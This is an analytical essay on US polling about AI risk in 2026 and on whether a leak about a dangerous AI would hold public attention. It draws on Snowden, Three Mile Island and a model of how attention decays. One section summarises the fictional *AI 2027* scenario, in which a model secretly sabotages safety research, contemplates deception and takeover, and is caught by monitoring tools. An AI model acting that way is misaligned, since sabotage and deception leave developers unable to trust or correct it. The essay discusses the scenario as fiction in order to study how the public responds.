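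Differences between the parties in 2026 ranged from small to very large.

| Question | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, July) | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| At least a moderate chance AI destroys humanity (*Politico*, September) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Development should pause (*Politico*, September) | 58 | 44 | 14 |
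| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53 | 29 | 24 |

The *Politico* figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Trump in 2024, not for Democrats and Republicans.

The table's gaps of 7 points in June and 24 in September come from different kinds of questions and can't be compared directly. Pew asked whether concern outweighed excitement, while YouGov's figures include only people who chose the strongest answer. A Republican who thought the risks "somewhat serious" could be among Pew's 49% but not YouGov's 29%. The two questions about pace are more comparable, and on those the gap grew from 12 points to 22, though they too came from different pollsters. If each poll included 500 to 700 supporters of each party, the margin of error for a change in the gap is about 10 points, so chance could account for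 the growth.

People may also have had different risks in mind. YouGov asked about the risks of AI in general, which could include job losses, pollution from data centers and human extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimize environmental harm from AI, while Republicans were more likely to want it to compete with other countries. The *Politico* poll found a smaller division on extinction alone, with the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

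Democrats may have been more worried about most things while a Republican was president, which could explain some of the gap on AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that in October Democrats placed more importance than Republicans on most issues.

Zaller's theory also offers an explanation. Trump had argued against slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, so Republicans who took their cue from him would have had a reason to resist the warnings. Conservatives' worry did stay level while liberals' rose by 19 points. But if Trump's cue had been strong, the theory implies that fewer Republicans would have thought AI was developing too fast than the 54% who did. The cue may have come too late to have more effect by September, or it may have competed with warnings from executives such as Elon Musk, whom many Republicans like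 and who endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

The parties still agreed on much policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Even if every opponent were a Republican and only a quarter of adults were Republicans, no more than 36% of Republicans would be opposed. In the 2025 poll cited by Public Citizen, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if progress was slower. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, and similar shares of both parties, thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

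Such agreement is easy to express because few people object to safety. The Reuters/Ipsos poll made the choice somewhat harder by setting safety against American leadership. Even so, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of other countries. Neither question mentioned a particular bill or a party's position on it. The parties also agreed about surveillance in 2002 but had divided by 2006.

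### One percent or less

Americans rarely mention AI when asked to name the country's problems in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has a category for the advancement of computers and technology, and 1% or less of Americans gave an answer in that category in every month from April to October 2026. In October, 26% named the government and 17% named inflation. The technology figure was this low before the Hugging Face breach and stayed this low after the September warnings.

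Quinnipiac and Chapman found far more concern because they asked people about AI directly.

AI was also not among voters' top priorities in surveys about the midterm elections of November 3. In July, before most of the disclosures, voters told Pew they most wanted to hear candidates talk about prices and the economy (Butler, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*, 2026). In late October, Saad found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Senior congressional staff had not expected AI to matter much either. In April, Punchbowl News asked them to choose the three issues that would be most important to voters, and 93% chose inflation while 6% chose AI or data centers (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

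Gallup's category probably misses some worry about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to a machine might answer "unemployment" or "the economy." *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers with that fear rose 7 points in a year, to 27%. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs like his. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Downs thought such discouragement was one reason people stop paying attention to a problem.

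Data centers may also have brought AI into some voters' decisions. Residents complained about noise and other local effects, and the Associated Press reported that the centers had become a prominent issue in major races. But voters who oppose a data center because of noise are not asking the government to prevent rogue agents, and a candidate could satisfy them by moving the center.

Voters who did care about the dangers of AI had no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, which gave the Democrats a chance to win support on the issue, but they had not yet gained much. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but AI is unlikely to have been a major reason, since so few people named it as a top problem.

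### Less than five months

Public pressure counts as sustained when attention stays raised for six months, a majority supports action and the issue is salient enough to affect votes. The six months after the Hugging Face disclosure end in January 2027, so the AI disclosures could not have met this standard by early December 2026, regardless of the polling.

Attention is the hardest condition to judge. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight. This figure is not comparable with the 27% who followed the Verizon story very closely in June 2013. In 2013, 35% did not follow that story at all closely, so at most 65% followed it to some degree, which is close to the 2026 figure. The Reuters/Ipsos question also asked about the companies' appeals rather than the hacks, and a single poll is not enough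 to estimate the half-life of public attention. Daily search records of the kind Preibusch used could help separate interest in the hacks from interest in Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay.

A majority wanted action in September under several question wordings, but a majority had also wanted it in 2025, so meeting this condition is little evidence of what the disclosures achieved. Support that lasted through a public argument over a particular law, with its drawbacks explained and party leaders on opposite sides, would be more informative.

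The issue did not rank high enough to affect many votes, at least through October. Of the three conditions, the disclosures most clearly failed to meet this one. That could change if a later incident caused deaths or disrupted something people use every day.

Companies and officials acted in the meantime. On September 29, the White House and leading AI companies announced voluntary safety commitments, including the use of outside auditors or evaluators. Curi reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticized, and that OpenAI backed an auditing bill in California at the last minute. Curi gives much of the credit to the researchers, whom the companies can't easily replace, but also mentions a growing political backlash. Zaller's point about small, intense groups applies here, because polls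 of the whole public would not detect the influence of a few hundred employees.

No poll described here can show how the public responded to the Axios report, the first story close to a leak. From November 20 to 23, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 citizens about the pace and regulation of AI, and Axios published its report on the morning of November 24. Six months after publication is late May 2027.

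## Would a leak about dangerous AI keep the public's attention?

Suppose an employee of an AI company gave a newspaper documents showing that the company's most advanced model was dangerous or was deceiving its developers. This section tests the claim that such a leak would produce public pressure lasting at least six months.

The best-known leak of this kind is fictional. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario about an invented American company called OpenBrain. In September 2027 its safety researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Its performance on some safety research improves when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest it is often thinking about deception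 and takeover, even during unrelated tasks. In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' internal memo to *The New York Times*.

"AI 2027" describes a fictional leak that a newspaper reports under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns." The story also covers the model's skill with biological weapons and its ability to do most white-collar jobs. In the huge backlash that follows, Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's actual polls from April to October 2026, no more than 1% gave an answer about computers or technology.

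The scenario doesn't attribute the whole 20% to the leak. OpenBrain is already unpopular in July, when 25% approve of it and 60% disapprove. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by about a percentage point in a year. Foreign propaganda bots add to the anger.

*AI 2027* gives its story two endings after the leak. In one, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of "immense public pressure." People remain angry but cannot agree on what they are angry about, and Congress sends payments to displaced workers. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. In November, most Americans favor negotiating a pause with China, but the president refuses. By the holidays, the economy is booming, phones are full of impressive new apps, and people dismiss the remaining critics because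 earlier warnings about AI did not come true.

Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore thought the same leak could plausibly lead either to a slowdown or to widespread optimism within three months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction," according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The scenario's 20% figure is an assumption, but it is specific enough to compare with real polls.

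### Why attention might fade

The public might lose interest quickly because the documents would be technical. Few readers could judge whether adding noise to a model reveals sabotage. In the scenario, other researchers and executives call the evidence inconclusive, and a real company could easily find experts to do the same on television. But people can understand the phrase "out of control" without understanding the memo. Few Americans are likely to have read the secret court order about Verizon's phone records, and approval of the NSA's data collection still fell over the following months. Technical evidence probably does more to help people dispute a leak than to make the public forget it.

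The lack of pictures is another reason an AI leak might get less attention. Far more people saw the Abu Ghraib photographs than heard a lot about the Afghan war logs, but the photographs did not raise attention to Iraq for long. Pictures seem to help a story reach more people at the start, without making it last. Even without pictures, an AI leak might contain something almost as vivid, such as a few lines in which a model describes how it plans to mislead its developers.

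A more serious problem is that most people would feel no harm. If developers catch a model deceiving them in a test, nobody outside the company is immediately worse off. Downs expected the public to lose interest in problems of this kind, where an AI model is useful but untrustworthy. A leak could, however, reveal harm that a company had hidden, such as a worse version of the Australian Medicare breach. Identifiable victims would then have reason to keep complaining.

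Party leaders would also take sides. If the president defended the company and the opposition attacked it, Zaller's theory implies that well-informed partisans would follow their own party's leaders, and a broad majority for action could shrink to one party's supporters. In September 2026, Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious.

But party conflict can keep an issue in the news, because the opposition has a reason to keep raising it. The parties' positions on AI are also less settled than this gap suggests. YouGov found that 45% of independents called the risks very serious, which puts them closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported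 for the Associated Press that worries about AI cross party lines. Many voters could therefore still move either way once party leaders argued over a leak.

### Why it might last

A leak in 2026 or 2027 would reach a public that was already worried, so journalists and politicians would not have to persuade people that AI can be dangerous. But people who are already worried have less room to change their minds. By October 1978, 56% of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their community and 35% did not. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania happened five months later. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, an article in *Resources*, reports that a poll soon afterwards found almost no change on that question, and suggests that an earlier shift in opinion had softened the accident's impact.

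People might also worry less about the kind of danger that a memo about a deceptive model would describe. The Quinnipiac University Poll found more concern about humans misusing AI than about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

Widespread distrust of AI companies' leaders should make it harder for them to reassure the public after a leak. But people who expect the worst of a company may not be surprised by a scandal. Distrust of one company also does not always keep people opposed to its whole industry. After Three Mile Island, majorities in several polls said the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had concealed the danger, yet support for building nuclear plants partly recovered within months.

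Daily use of AI seems more likely to make people comfortable with it than to keep them alarmed by a leak. Someone who uses a chatbot at work could think of the leak every time they opened it, whereas few Americans ever knowingly encountered an NSA program. But each ordinary, useful session would also be a small reason to stop worrying. In the ending of *AI 2027* where development continues, enjoyable and useful products help end the public's alarm. The Snowden disclosures named some of the most widely used internet services, and few people started using tools to protect themselves.

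Fear of losing work is more personal, and it was growing in 2026. Local objections to AI were stronger still. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed. These grievances would not disappear when newspapers stopped covering a leak.

Job fears would probably keep AI in the news after a leak, but they may not lead to demands for safer models. Labow found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A politician could satisfy many of those who want workers protected with payments or retraining, much as Congress does in *AI 2027*, and leave the models unchanged. People could keep arguing about AI without discussing the danger described in the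 memo.

### What if the disclosures keep coming?

The most promising argument that public attention would last is that each new incident might come before people had forgotten the last one. A simple model with round numbers illustrates how often incidents would have to occur, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose each disclosure adds 12 points of excess attention, the size of the rise in interest in Afghanistan after the war logs. Suppose also that the excess halves every two weeks, close to the estimate for visits to web pages about surveillance after the first Snowden stories. Call the added attention *A*, the half-life *h*, and the time between disclosures *T*. By the time the next disclosure arrives, the excess has shrunk to a fraction *r* of its last peak:

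r = 2<sup>−T/h</sup>

The next peak consists of the new points plus whatever remains of the old ones:

P<sub>n</sub> = A + r × P<sub>n−1</sub> = A × (1 + r + r² + … + r<sup>n−1</sup>)

Since *r* is less than 1, this sum levels off. The peaks approach A ÷ (1 − r), and the troughs just before each new disclosure approach that figure minus A.

If disclosures come every four weeks, attention halves twice between them, so r = 1/4. The peaks settle at 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 points and the troughs at 4. If disclosures come every twelve weeks, attention halves six times, so r = 1/64. The peaks then settle at 12.2 points and the troughs at 0.2, so attention almost vanishes between disclosures. Once the pattern has settled, excess attention averages A × h ÷ (T × ln 2), which is 8.7 points with a disclosure every four weeks and 2.9 with one every twelve.

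If 20% of adults followed AI dangers very closely before the disclosures began, monthly disclosures would keep the share between 24% and 36%. That would meet the attention condition for sustained pressure. Pollsters might have trouble detecting the increase, because a survey taken just before a disclosure would show a rise of only 4 points, which is within the margin of error for a change between two typical polls.

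The Snowden record suggests that the model overestimates how well repeated disclosures hold attention. In the model, weekly disclosures produce peaks of 41 points and troughs of 29, so a steady supply of stories should have raised attention during the summer of 2013. But Preibusch found that visits to pages about surveillance returned to normal within weeks, while coverage continued. Each new article seems to have interested people less as they grew used to the story.

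To allow for this in the model, suppose each disclosure adds three-quarters as much attention as the one before. The table shows excess attention immediately after each monthly disclosure.

| Week | Each disclosure adds 12 points | Each adds three-quarters as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
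| 24 | 16.0 | 3.2 |

By the sixth month, even the peaks in the right-hand column are too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The three-quarters figure is invented, and no study of the earlier leaks measured it. Web visits may also exaggerate how fast people lost interest in Snowden's disclosures, since few people look up the same subject twice.

People may also get used to one kind of story without getting used to others. Most of the Snowden articles were about surveillance that readers could not see or feel, but the Gulf oil leak held the public's attention while oil was still flowing and television could show it. The public would probably pay little attention to a tenth report of an AI agent misbehaving in a test, but much more to the first report of an agent shutting down a hospital.

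### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Attention can fade while opinion stays changed. Nuclear power is a good case to study because pollsters asked Americans about it for decades, before and after two famous accidents. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. It released relatively little radiation and killed nobody, but almost everyone heard about it, and 41% of people in one national poll were "deeply disturbed." On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. It was by far the worst nuclear accident the world had seen.

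The table combines the Harris poll's figures, from Resources, with two questions from Gallup.

| Question | Before Three Mile Island | Just after | 1980 | Just after Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of supporters over opponents of building more plants (Harris, points) | 26 | 1 | 12 | – |
| Want to cut back nuclear power until stricter rules are in place (Gallup, %) | 40 | 66 | 55 | 66 |
| Against a plant in their area (Gallup, %) | 45 | 60 | – | 73 |

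After Three Mile Island, the lead of nuclear power's supporters in the Harris poll fell by 25 points, and it was still 14 points below its earlier level in January 1980, nine months later. In Gallup's poll, support for cutting back on nuclear power rose by 26 points, and 15 points of that rise remained in 1980. More than half of each change therefore lasted for months, whereas attention to the cables and to surveillance fell by half within a few weeks.

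The accident may not have caused all of this. Opposition was already growing in the months before it, and Gallup's "before" figures date from 1976. Support also recovered unevenly in Harris's polls. Supporters' lead was back to 19 points in August 1979, but opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls around late October, when a presidential commission reported on the accident. The official investigation seems to have revived a reaction that had mostly faded. A leak about AI could provoke a similar second reaction if Congress held hearings or published a report some months later.

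Fear of another accident does not fully explain the change. The share calling nuclear plants "not so safe" was only 2 points higher in the week after Three Mile Island than in October 1978. The article in Resources suggests that the accident was ambiguous enough for people to interpret it according to what they already believed. Supporters of nuclear power noticed that the emergency systems had worked, while opponents thought only luck had prevented a disaster. A leaked memo about a dangerous model that developers had caught in time would be just as open to interpretation.

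People were much more willing to slow nuclear power down than to give it up. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but no more than 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. In September 2026, more people likewise chose to slow AI development than to stop it.

Researchers disagree about how much Chernobyl added to opposition to nuclear power. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes a public that turned from support to ambivalence after Three Mile Island and to firm opposition after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favor. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports Rosa as concluding that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Bisconti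 Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* finds that support dipped slightly after Chernobyl and had more than recovered by the fall. Bisconti specializes in polls about nuclear energy and is more favorable to the industry than Rosa, but on this point it agrees with IEEE Spectrum.

If that is right, the lasting change came from several years of events rather than one dramatic accident. Rosa also blames the industry's misleading assurances about safety, cost and waste. Many people saw little need for new plants once energy became cheap. After Three Mile Island, large majorities had said they would prefer coal or solar power, so opposing nuclear plants did not seem to require giving anything up. People who use AI every day might find a slowdown harder to support if they thought they would have to give something up.

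Many Americans still supported nuclear power in general despite lasting opposition to new plants. Bolsen and Cook's *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006* reports an Associated Press poll that found 45% in favor of using nuclear power to generate electricity and 31% against, in the same month that Rosa's source found 60% against building more plants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* adds that support had been 10 points higher in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. About half thought a serious accident was likely in both years, so something other than fear of accidents must have lowered support during the 1990s.

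Opinion later swung back and forth. In Gallup's polls, support for using nuclear energy for electricity rose from 46% in 2001 to 56% in 2006 as energy prices climbed, and reached 62% in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, CBS News found approval of new plants 14 points lower than in 2008, and ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) reported an 11-point rise in opposition. Gallup found support down to 44% in 2016 and attributed the decline more to cheap oil and gas than to concern about accidents. By 2019 Gallup found the country evenly split, with 65% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats in favor. Bisconti Research (2026) puts support at 77%, but its figures have no category for undecided people, so they probably overstate the change.

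Even when most people opposed new nuclear plants, they were not necessarily pressing for anything. Pollsters asked the most questions about energy in 1979 and fewer as prices fell, and Bisconti describes energy as "off the public agenda" by 1982. The Three Mile Island accident also cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, because they placed the last order in 1978, the year before. The public stayed wary of nuclear power for years without paying it much attention, and an AI leak could leave a similar wariness. But a memo describing what a model might do would probably change fewer minds than Three Mile Island, an actual accident that forced people from their homes.

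### Signs to look for in the first six months

Polls could start to show which side was right well before six months had passed. The thresholds in the table are judgments, set at levels ordinary surveys could detect.

| Measure | Favors fast decay | Favors persistence |
|---|---|---|
| News interest in the dangers of AI | Half the excess is gone within a month, and all of it by the third month | Interest stays clearly above its earlier level every month, even without a new incident |
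| Reaction to the next disclosure | A smaller rise than after the leak | A rise at least as large |
| Gallup's category for computers and technology | 1% or 2% | 5% or more for several months in a row |
| Support for a particular bill after party leaders take sides | Falls below half | A majority holds, including many supporters of the party opposing the bill |
| What worried people ask for | Help for workers, or no data center nearby | Limits on the models themselves |

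In a poll of 1,000 people, a rise from 1% to 5% in Gallup's category would be well beyond sampling error, though 5% would still be only a quarter of the figure in *AI 2027*. The rise would also have to last beyond the first month to show lasting attention, since a week of heavy coverage could produce a single high reading.

Another sign would be more congressional staff seeing AI as a top issue for voters. In an April 2026 Punchbowl News survey, 7% of senior Democratic staff in Congress and 5% of Republican staff put AI or data centers among voters' three most important issues. If those figures were still so low several months after a leak, the public's alarm would not have reached the people best placed to act on it.

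News interest might collapse within a month while support for a strict law kept growing, as disapproval of the NSA's program grew after most people had stopped reading about it. That would be evidence against sustained public pressure, but the growing support would still be a lasting effect of the leak. Pollsters could detect this effect only if they had asked the same questions before the leak, and nobody will know the date in advance. Gallup already asks its question every month, but pollsters would have to start now to ask regularly how closely people follow the dangers of AI.
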